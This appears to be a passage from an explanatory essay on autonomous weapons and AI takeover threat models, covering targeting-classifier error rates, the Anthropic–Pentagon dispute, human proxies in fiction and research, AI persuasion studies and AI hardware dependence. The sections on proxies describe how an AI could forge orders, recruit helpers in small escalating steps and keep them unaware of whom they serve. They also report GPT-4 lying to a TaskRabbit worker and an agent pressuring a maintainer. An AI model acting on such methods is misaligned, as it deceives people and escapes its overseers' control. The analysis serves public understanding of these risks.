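Weapons with autonomous functions have also raised concern in Sudan and the Middle East. The United States is trying to catch up. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, roughly 240 times as much. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through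 Project Agincourt*. These are plans and requests, and military programmes often arrive late, but they suggest that the United States doesn't expect people to keep piloting every drone.

### Harm without rebellion

An autonomous weapon can kill many of the wrong people while working exactly as its makers intended. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, and the only lawful targets are 100 enemy fighters. The weapon's classifier, the software that decides who is a target, correctly flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 fighters and 495 other people, so 84% of the 590 people it flags are not lawful targets.

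Where only 1% of people are fighters, a classifier that is right 95% of the time will mistake more people for fighters than it correctly identifies, because its 5% error rate among non-fighters applies to a group 99 times as large. This surprises many people because 95% sounds accurate. The same classifier gives very different results where the share of fighters is different.

| Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are not targets |
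|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 9,000 | 8,550 | 50 | 0.6% |

A manufacturer that tests the weapon on equal numbers of fighters and civilians will find that only 5% of those flagged are civilians. This may be roughly true in a trench, where nearly everyone is a soldier. An army that then uses the weapon in a town will get the result in the first row of the table. To reduce the civilian share of those flagged there to 10%, the manufacturer would have to cut the rate at which the weapon flags civilians from 5% to about 0.1%. Real performance might be worse than in the test, since fighters try to avoid being identified.

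Human review helps if the officer's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If he reviews all 590 people with the same error rates as the machine, he will approve about 90 fighters and 25 others, cutting the share of wrong targets from 84% to about 22%. But an officer who looks at the same blurry picture as the machine will tend to make the same mistakes, and one who trusts the machine will approve nearly everything. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, though the army knew that about 10% of the program's choices were wrong. If both figures are right, the program wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify militants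 and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Software that only recommends targets can therefore do much the same harm as an autonomous weapon. The legal difference is that an officer who approves a strike is clearly responsible for it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly whom it will hit, when or where. The law of war still requires that person to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, which is hard to judge without knowing where the attack will happen.

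### The fight over limits

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over whether a company can set limits on military AI. Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract and wanted to keep its safeguards against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any limits from a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under a law meant to prevent foreign sabotage. The government had never before publicly done this to an American company.

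Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic argued that AI models are not yet reliable enough to use safely in weapons, while the Pentagon argued that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Both could be right, since an elected government can have the authority to use a weapon that doesn't work very well. The classifier example suggests that Anthropic's point is serious, though a language model's errors would be harder to count than a classifier's.

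The courts have disagreed. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that it was "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the department could reasonably fear the company would change Claude to stop it doing military tasks. The military was still using Claude in March to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

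Trump's June memorandum applied the Pentagon's position more broadly. It orders agencies to prevent companies from disabling or substantially changing, without the government's approval, any AI system that the military relies on. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy, which many people read as a response to Anthropic.

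Governments have made less progress on international limits. They have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November that year without a mandate to negotiate one. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop some kind of instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

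Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. Russia also dragged out the talks, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's reporting. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one, although few countries have more to gain from drones that keep working when jammed.

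The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty and would presumably stay out of this one too. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because an inspector can count landmines but may be unable to tell whether a software update has made a piloted drone autonomous.

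### Film images and public opinion

Campaigners for a ban have both used film images and tried to soften them. The name of their coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recalls *The Terminator*, but the group launched in London in 2013 with a friendly robot outside Parliament. Diplomats say "lethal autonomous weapons systems" instead of "killer robots". *Slaughterbots*, which its makers showed to delegates at the talks in Geneva, uses film techniques but has no humanoid robots or machine rebellion. Newspapers are less careful and have often used pictures of Terminators to illustrate articles about the talks.

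Supporters of autonomous weapons accuse campaigners for a ban of frightening the public with science fiction. The political scientist Charli Carpenter disagrees in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, which draws on interviews with leading campaigners and visits to their events. The term "killer robots" does seem to affect media coverage, but Carpenter reports survey evidence that it made people no more likely to support a ban campaign than a neutral description did.

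She and Kevin Young tested the effect of films more directly in a survey experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the respondents answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that they would already be thinking about science fiction, and the other half answered them afterwards. The survey also varied whether it called the weapons "killer robots".

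Neither the order of the questions nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that the weapons themselves frighten people more than the films do.

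The experiment is good evidence against the simple scaremongering charge that campaigners win people over by mentioning robots. It can't show that films have had little influence over a lifetime. Nearly everyone in the sample had probably heard of the Terminator, and a question about it can't have much effect on someone who already thinks of it whenever weapons and robots come up. The researchers also couldn't assign people to watch science fiction, so fans may have been more opposed for some other reason. The results predate ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day might respond differently.

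### What attack machines add to a takeover

People who seize power by force have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those others sometimes refuse. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within a day. Most soldiers in most coups obey, but plotters can't be sure they will, and this probably deters many from trying.

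At three to six people per drone, an attack with 10,000 of today's drones at once would need 30,000 to 60,000 people, any of whom could refuse or warn someone. If one operator could supervise 100 autonomous drones, 100 operators would be enough, and a plotter could pick them for loyalty. The attack would still need mechanics, drivers and people to load the explosives. They could also refuse, but they might not know what the attack was for until it was over.

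If a general did this, it would be misuse and not an AI takeover, unless the AI could overrule him. It might be able to if it ran the software that sends the drones their orders, or could forge a commander's orders. It might also persuade the commander. Some of these methods could work with an army of human soldiers too, since soldiers can believe a forged order. But a soldier ordered to fire on his own parliament will probably question the order, while a drone will check it only if someone has designed it to.

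Who can give the orders therefore matters at least as much as how autonomous the weapons are. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together in an Autonomous Warfare Command under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial capability by October 2027. The plan is mainly meant to speed up the purchase and adoption of drones, and the commander would need Senate confirmation, so it doesn't give one person the power to launch every drone. Bondar and Mande also want common software that can integrate any drone from any service. Each service now builds its own software, which Bondar and Mande reasonably regard as a military weakness. However, the separate systems are also a partial safeguard, because an intruder would have to break into several of them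 to control most of the drones.

In a letter about the Pentagon's update of its directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents. An AI could try the same thing. The directive requires protection against tampering and clear procedures for switching weapons off, but an off switch that works through software is only as reliable as that software. The rule that companies can't disable military AI would make it harder for a company, or for an AI that had gained control of one, to interfere with weapons. But it would also remove one of the parties that might refuse to help a president who used the weapons against his own country.

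A very capable AI might not need weapons of this kind. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs gain control mainly because both governments trust them, and they use drones only against people who survive their biological weapons. Humanoid armies seem especially inefficient. A robot with legs needs many joints and motors just to stay upright, and it is a large, slow target for a flying drone that costs far less. A human shape is useful for climbing stairs and handling tools made for people, or for deception, as in "Second Variety". On screen, it also allows an actor to play the robot.

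The reply about humanoids is convincing, but it doesn't apply to attack machines in general. An AI that had gained control would still have to protect its data centres, perhaps for years, from people trying to cut their power, and cheap armed drones would be good at guarding buildings. A less capable AI that couldn't design a virus or outwit two governments would have more use for existing weapons. A would-be dictator might need such weapons most, because he usually can't win without soldiers and can't be certain that they will obey. A persuasive AI with money could also recruit human guards, who would need less maintenance and might never find out whom they were working for.

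## Humans who act for a machine

A human proxy is a person or institution that carries out an AI's plan. A guard who looks after a building for an AI is a proxy even if he doesn't know who employs him. A company head who uses an AI to seize power for himself is not a proxy, because the plan is his own. Takeover stories without a robot army depend heavily on proxies, since software can't open a crate or walk into a laboratory.

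People comply for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what would make them stop.

| Kind of proxy | Why the person complies | What would make the person stop |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Wants the money | A missed payment, a better offer or too much risk |
| Deceived | Misunderstands the task or who wants it done | Learning the truth |
| Coerced | Fears what the AI will do otherwise | Protection from the threat, or no longer believing it |
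| Convinced | Believes in the AI or its aims | Losing that belief |
| Official | The procedure says to follow the machine's advice | A new procedure, or the nerve to break the old one |

The official is the easiest to overlook, because he breaks no rule and may be unenthusiastic about AI. A bank clerk who rejects a loan because of a computer's output is a harmless example, as long as the computer has no plan of its own. One person can belong to several kinds at once, and fictional AIs often combine these kinds on purpose.

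### Recruits in four stories

In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, an AI called Wintermute wants to merge with its other half, but its programming and the law prevent it from doing so alone. It hires a crew to break through the other AI's defences while also getting a password from an heiress in a guarded villa in orbit. It offers the hacker Case a cure for his nervous system, which a former employer damaged after catching him stealing. The cure comes with a slow poison that will cripple him again unless he finishes the job. This deters him from quitting when the work becomes too dangerous, as he could if he worked only for pay. Another recruit, Peter Riviera, changes sides once he is inside the villa.

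The crew's apparent boss, Armitage, doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds. Wintermute created him by building a new personality over that of Willis Corto, an officer whose mind had broken down after a disastrous mission. Armitage has no wish to defect, but Corto's memories return during the job and Wintermute has to kill him. Wintermute controls Armitage more completely than its other proxies, yet he is less dependable than Case, who finds out whom he is working for and carries on because he still wants to be paid and cured.

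Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) has a wider range of recruits. Matthew Sobol, a game designer, dies of brain cancer and leaves behind a program that starts carrying out his plan when his obituary appears. It secretly takes over hundreds of companies and uses their money to hire people. It gives a fired reporter a new career, gets a convict out of prison, and recruits Brian Gragg, a young criminal, after he solves a hidden level in one of Sobol's games.

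In the novel's best example of coercion, the Daemon frames Peter Sebeck, the detective who first investigated it. The government knows he is innocent but rushes him to execution to protect the companies whose systems the Daemon has infected. The Daemon secretly saves him. Threatening Sobol in return is useless because he is dead, and the program can't be scared into backing down. A machine's threat can therefore be more believable than the same threat from a person, who might give in. But the threat works only while the Daemon controls those systems, so good backups would have helped Sebeck by weakening it.

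In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), two AIs, the Machine and Samaritan, fight through human agents, some of whom act out of conviction and others because it is their job. The Machine was built to find terrorists for the US government. Sameen Shaw, a government assassin, kills people it has identified without knowing that the names come from an AI. She is a good officer and the names have always been right, so she has no reason to ask about their source. When her partner looks into one of the targets, their employers try to kill them both. Shaw stops because of this betrayal, and the AI's advice has little to do with her decision.

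Samaritan's most loyal agent, John Greer, is a former British spy who thinks the world would be better if Samaritan ran it. He dies in a failed attempt to kill the Machine's inventor. Nobody could have paid him to make that attempt or to abandon it. Believers like him are useful to an AI but hard to find, and they may argue with it if it departs from their beliefs.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it and runs the copy on 2,000 processors that nobody monitors. It then spends months recruiting helpers by befriending lonely people, bribing researchers, and using blackmail. It also earns wages as a remote freelancer, with a fake face for video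 interviews. Someone keeps advanced robots for it in a barn.

Deception causes most of the harm. A researcher in San Francisco makes a virus at his AI's suggestion, believing it will cure several diseases. The records show the AI warning him against the plan, so his claim that it was the AI's idea sounds like an excuse. The virus gets out partly because someone has distracted a security monitor and the neighbours are playing bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. None of these people wants to harm anyone. The researcher would probably have stopped if someone had told him the truth a week earlier, but nobody who knew it had any reason to tell him.

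The book presents such details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. On its website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story was meant to be especially slow and comprehensible, and to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. But the long list of options makes the story too easy on Sable. It often succeeds by what the study guide calls "one of several possible methods", so the story never has to show a method failing. A researcher who reported the bribe would have tested the plan more severely.

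### Handing over control without a fight

An AI can get people to act for it without threats or lies if they would rather let it decide. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers, the Machines, manage the world economy in 2052. They start making small mistakes that harm members of an anti-Machine society. Stephen Byerley, the elected head of the world government, suspects the society of trying to discredit the Machines by disobeying their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they are quietly pushing their opponents out of positions of influence.

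Nearly everyone in the story is an official proxy. Managers follow the Machines' figures because that is how the economy works, and they can't check the figures without doing the calculation themselves. Byerley is horrified at first. Calvin replies that people never controlled their future, since economic and natural forces always did. Her answer is rather glib, because people could at least argue with one another about those forces and sometimes change them. It also relies on the Machines being unable to harm humanity, a guarantee that real AI lacks. Nobody today can be sure what a trained AI will do once no one can overrule it.

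In Neal Asher's Polity novels, AIs rule a rich interstellar society after the Quiet War, a takeover with hardly any fighting. A passage from *Brass Man*, quoted in the blog post *Quiet War*, calls it "a slow usurpation of human political and military power". People already despised their politicians, soon noticed that the AIs did a better job, and were too comfortable to revolt. The post argues that a quiet war of our own has begun, though no AI is coordinating it, as companies and governments hand decisions on hiring, lending and much else to software. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but the post cites researchers who expect overseers to approve whatever the machine recommends. If they are right, the law will put more people in official roles where they act for a machine.

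Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a full argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also, less obviously, because these systems need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so a business that wants to make money usually has to hire people and sell them something they like. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative.

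If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this need disappears. A company that insists on human managers loses to competitors that use AI. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies can use their new wealth to influence the politics and culture that might otherwise have restrained them. People as a whole could lose control this way even if no AI sought power and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

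Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but the economy increasingly serves purposes they didn't choose, much as in Asher's novels. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs in a world that looks prosperous in economic statistics. They think this could end in extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

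A serious objection is that people would have time to react. At first they hold nearly all the votes and property and command all the armies, and the scenarios assume that their AIs do what they are told. Someone could ask such an AI whether he was losing influence and what to do about it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That seems a lot to assume, since mass unemployment would probably cause strikes, new parties and perhaps riots long before the labour share of income approached zero, and a frightened government can slow a technology down.

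The reply is that each firm may see that everyone would be better off if all firms kept human managers, and still replace its own because its competitors will. The same applies to countries. But this argument is weaker where one government can bind all the competitors. Many countries banned child labour, for example, although it was profitable. Oil offers some evidence about how governments might behave if they depended on AI profits. Governments that depend on oil revenue often answer to their citizens less than those that depend on taxes, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that the order of events matters, and that rules on who shares in AI profits would be much easier to pass before those profits dominate the budget.

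Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into the definition of a proxy, because there may be no AI whose plan people are carrying out. If an AI did have a plan, it would be much easier to carry out in such a world, since millions of people would already be in the habit of following that AI's advice.

### How persuasive AI is

For AIs that do have to win people over, there are now good measurements of at least their ability to change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. In most groups, the human persuaders could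 win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and they chose the topics and had paid time to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
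| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They improved only slightly, possibly by chance. The AI normally answered at once with about 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

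The AI was probably more persuasive at full speed because it presented more facts, or claims that sounded like facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation then, and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In a takeover story, an AI that pretends to be a human friend or colleague would have to type at human speed, and so would lose the advantage these experiments measured. It would still be about as persuasive as a world-class debater.

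The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results are impressive, but giving away a pound is a much smaller act than stealing a virus. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody asked them to break a law or betray an employer. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A proxy who must keep a secret for a year would need more lasting persuasion. An AI could talk to him every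 day, but no one has yet tested the effect of doing so.

Pressure on a real person can also fail. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its tests had pressured a real software maintainer, who refused. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a sceptical essay, points out that prisoners generally don't talk their way out of prison, even though security is imperfect. Guards expect them to try and have a simple rule to follow.

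The comparison is less comforting outside a prison, because an AI on the internet can choose whom to talk to. Suppose one person in 10,000 would help with a serious crime if someone asked in the right way. An AI that asked a million people would find 100 of them. But the other 999,900 would refuse, and if just one in a thousand of them went to the police, there would be about 1,000 reports. Like human recruiters, a careful AI would start with harmless requests and ask for more only from people who kept saying yes. That would lead to fewer reports, but it would take longer, and some people would still get suspicious.

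### AI agents that hire people

An AI may not need much persuasion to get people to run ordinary errands. RentAHuman, a website that launched in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when the job is done. One early job paid $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Other jobs included counting pigeons and trying out restaurants, according to Daily Friend (2026), which cites a report in WIRED.

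It is hard to tell how serious the site is. The Decoder thought it was probably a joke, while Gizmodo concluded that its founder meant it to work. The site claimed 70,000 sign-ups, but signing up is free, and Gizmodo advised readers to be skeptical of the figure. Most of the known jobs look like publicity stunts, and the money presumably came from whoever set up the agent. The site does show that plenty of people are at least willing to say they would work for a machine, and that paying them is easy. It provides no evidence that they would do anything dangerous.

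An AI with something to hide would do better on an ordinary freelance site, where people don't expect a machine. A small precedent came in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, when outside testers had the model ask a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but it didn't recruit the worker on its own, because a researcher operated the website for it.

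In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biological laboratory. Whether two people would be enough depends on how much of the work takes practical skill that an AI can't put into written instructions.

### Keeping proxies secret

Human proxies in fiction are unusually discreet, whereas real people get drunk, confide in their spouses, quarrel about money and get arrested for unrelated crimes. Each proxy may pose little risk alone, but the combined risk grows quickly with their number. If each independently has a 1% chance per month of exposing the plan, the chance that 100 proxies keep it secret for a month is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

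| Number of proxies | Still secret after a month | Still secret after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 30% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically zero |

The 1% is an invented figure, and the risks, like the routes to a takeover, aren't really independent. One police investigation might catch everyone or no one, and an arrested proxy may name others. Exposure also matters only if someone acts on it, and the police may not believe a man who says a computer told him to do it. Even so, a writer whose plot has thousands of knowing helpers and a year of preparation should explain why nobody talked. *Daemon* handles this better than most, because the authorities learn about the program early and its power over companies protects it.

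The usual reply is that most proxies don't need to know whom they serve. In *Person of Interest*, the Machine's inventor designed it to delete its memory every night, so the Machine sets up a company whose clerks type the memory back in from printouts. The clerks think they are doing dull office work, so they can talk about their jobs at home without exposing the Machine.

The plan is much more likely to stay secret if people know this little. Suppose only two of the 100 proxies know about the AI and each still has a 1% chance of exposing the plan in a given month, while the other 98 each have a 0.02% chance. The plan then stays secret for a month with probability 0.99<sup>2</sup> × 0.9998<sup>98</sup>, or about 96%, and for a year with probability 62%. An AI could also do without the two who know, since it can pose as any number of human employers at once, which a human conspirator can't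 easily do.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a real case of this. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom had no idea what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted dials on machines that separated uranium and learned what they had been doing only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The secret did reach the Soviet Union, but people who understood the work, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed it on.

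The project also had fences, censors and a patriotic explanation for the secrecy, which an AI hiring strangers would lack. People who don't know the purpose of their work can't improvise when something goes wrong, and some tasks are hard to disguise. A courier will carry a sealed box with few questions, but a trained biologist growing a dangerous virus can usually recognize the danger, so the AI would need a cover story as good as Sable's. Investigators may also learn more by looking at the tasks than at the people. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse an order for part of a deadly virus without knowing whether the customer works for a university, a terrorist or an AI.

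## What the machines need to keep running

An AI that never bribed, fooled or threatened anyone would still need the millions of people who generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its pumps. Hardly any of them think of themselves as working for an AI, and they aren't its proxies, because they are carrying out their employers' plans. But if they all stopped working, the AI would stop too. A few takeover stories depend on this in their plots, while in many others the machines run for decades without anyone supplying spare parts.

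### From the power station to the engineer's memory

An AI on present hardware needs at least seven inputs to keep running. The times in the table are rough guesses for a large data centre that loses one input and keeps the others.

| Input | Who supplies it now | How soon the AI would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power station crews, grid operators, fuel suppliers | At once, or after a few days on diesel generators |
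| Cooling | People who run chillers, pumps and water supplies | Minutes |
| Repair work | Technicians and electricians | Days to weeks |
| Spare parts | Makers of fans, pumps and transformers | Weeks to months |
| New chips | A handful of companies, mostly in East Asia | Years |
| Raw materials | Miners and refiners | Years |
| Unwritten know-how | Experienced engineers | Whenever something unfamiliar breaks |

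According to an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, spread around the world with a few key companies at each step. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

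Fiction mostly focuses on needs whose loss stops a machine quickly, such as electricity. Pulling a plug takes a second of screen time, and audiences understand it. Spare parts sometimes appear, as in *Sea of Rust*, where robots scavenge them from other robots. Cooling, refining and know-how hardly ever do, probably because a shortage of transformers is hard to make exciting. This gives audiences the wrong idea of where an AI is vulnerable. An AI can guard a generator, and its software can move to another building if someone cuts the power, but it can't move a chip factory or the knowledge held by the people who run it.

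### Four stories about dependence

Butler thought about a machine's suppliers more carefully than most later writers. In *Erewhon*, a philosopher has written a treatise that persuaded a whole country to destroy nearly all the machinery of the previous 271 years. The treatise lists the people who work to feed a steam engine, including miners, coal merchants, and the crews of coal trains and ships. The philosopher asks whether more people already tend machines than tend other people. He also answers the objection that machines can't reproduce because people have to build them. Red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, he argues, but nobody says it has no reproductive system, because the bees are part of that system.

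In *Erewhon*, people and machines depend on each other. According to the novel's treatise, people would be extinct in six weeks if every machine disappeared, including knives. Clover and bees also need each other, and neither is in charge, so a machine's need for people doesn't establish which one is in control. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike bees, can go on strike.

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* discover too late that they depend on humans to make new robots. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. According to Seton Hill University, one of their leaders promises to build "a thousand steam-powered mothers" that will fill the earth with robots. In the epilogue, the robots have dug up a billion tons of coal in a year and nine million spindles run day and night, but the machines that should make new robots turn out shapeless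 clods. Eight million robots have died that year, and they expect none to be left within twenty years, which implies a population of about 160 million if the rate is steady. They offer Alquist the earth for the formula for making robots. He doesn't have it, because a human character burnt it during the revolt, and the scientists who might have rediscovered it are dead.

Čapek's robots have plenty of energy, raw materials and labour, but they are dying out because they lack know-how. They nearly get it through a trade earlier in the play, when the besieged managers decide to offer the manuscript in exchange for their lives, then learn that it has been burned. Čapek saves the robots at the end by letting two of them fall in love, which has no parallel for real machines. The single manuscript is also a plot convenience. Real industrial knowledge is spread over thousands of people, so nobody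 could destroy or seize it in one evening.

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories have gone on making consumer goods since a nuclear war, mining their own ore and repairing themselves. They have instructions to stop when people can produce for themselves again, but people can't start because the factories take all the raw materials. The survivors pile up tungsten, the metal in shortest supply, where two factories will both claim it. The factories go to war and wreck each other. Afterwards the survivors find that one factory is still working deep underground, firing off metal seeds that grow into tiny new factories.

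The automated factories in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" are probably the closest thing in older fiction to machines that can run without people. They still need ore, and people with almost no weapons exploit this by using a pile of tungsten to start a war between factories. The trick would work less well on machines that could communicate and share the tungsten.

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) reverses the problem, with people depending on a machine they can't repair. They live alone in underground cells, and the Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. It has no aims and doesn't rebel. People have served it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", each knowing his own duties better and his neighbour's less, until no one understands the whole machine. The first fault is a gasping noise in the music. Then the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water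 stinks, and one night the beds fail to appear. Complaints go to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. The light and air later fail, and the people in the city die.

A fleet of repair robots would have the same problem. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and another robot takes 25 hours to mend it. Repairs then use a quarter of the fleet's working time. If a repair takes 100 hours, the robots do nothing but mend one another, and if it takes longer, the fleet shrinks until the last robot stops. The robots also have to make spare parts and mine the metal for them. The repairs and this extra work must together fit into the same 100 hours.

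### The human battery

*The Matrix* (1999) is the most famous film to depict how machines get their energy. People have darkened the sky to deprive the machines of sunlight, so the machines grow people in pods and run on their body heat. The machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living.

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of it from food. A machine can turn heat into work only by letting it flow to something cooler, and the largest share it can convert depends on the two temperatures, measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37°C (310 kelvin) and surroundings at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%. A perfect engine would get about 5.5 watts from each person, enough to charge a phone slowly.

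According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. The machines in the film would need about 170 million people to power it, more than the population of Russia. Those people's food would supply about 17 gigawatts, 18 times what the machines would get back from them. If the machines instead burned the food in an ordinary power station that was 40% efficient, they could run seven such data centres without any people.

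Real engines do much worse than the theoretical limit when the temperature difference is this small. The data centre turns nearly all its 946 megawatts into warm air and water, and its operators don't try to turn that heat back into electricity. Feeding the dead to the living doesn't help much either, because an adult body contains only enough energy to feed another adult for about two months. In the film, the machines combine body heat with a form of fusion, but if they had working fusion, they would have no reason to keep the pods.

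According to a popular story with little evidence behind it, an early draft had the machines use human brains as processors. That would at least make some sense. Keeping people to do maintenance would too, because a person's ability to find out why a pump is rattling and fix it is more useful than the 5.5 watts of power their body heat could supply.

### What self-sufficiency would take

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets out what AI systems would need in order to do without human workers. In this January essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, a term so vague that some people think companies have already built it. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly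 died. The definition deliberately includes the machinery, so an AI clever enough to run a power station isn't self-sufficient if people still run all the power stations.

In her account, the AIs would first have to stay switched on. With hardware like today's, they would need robots to maintain and eventually replace power lines and buildings. Next they would have to make copies of themselves. They could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but that has a limit. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations.

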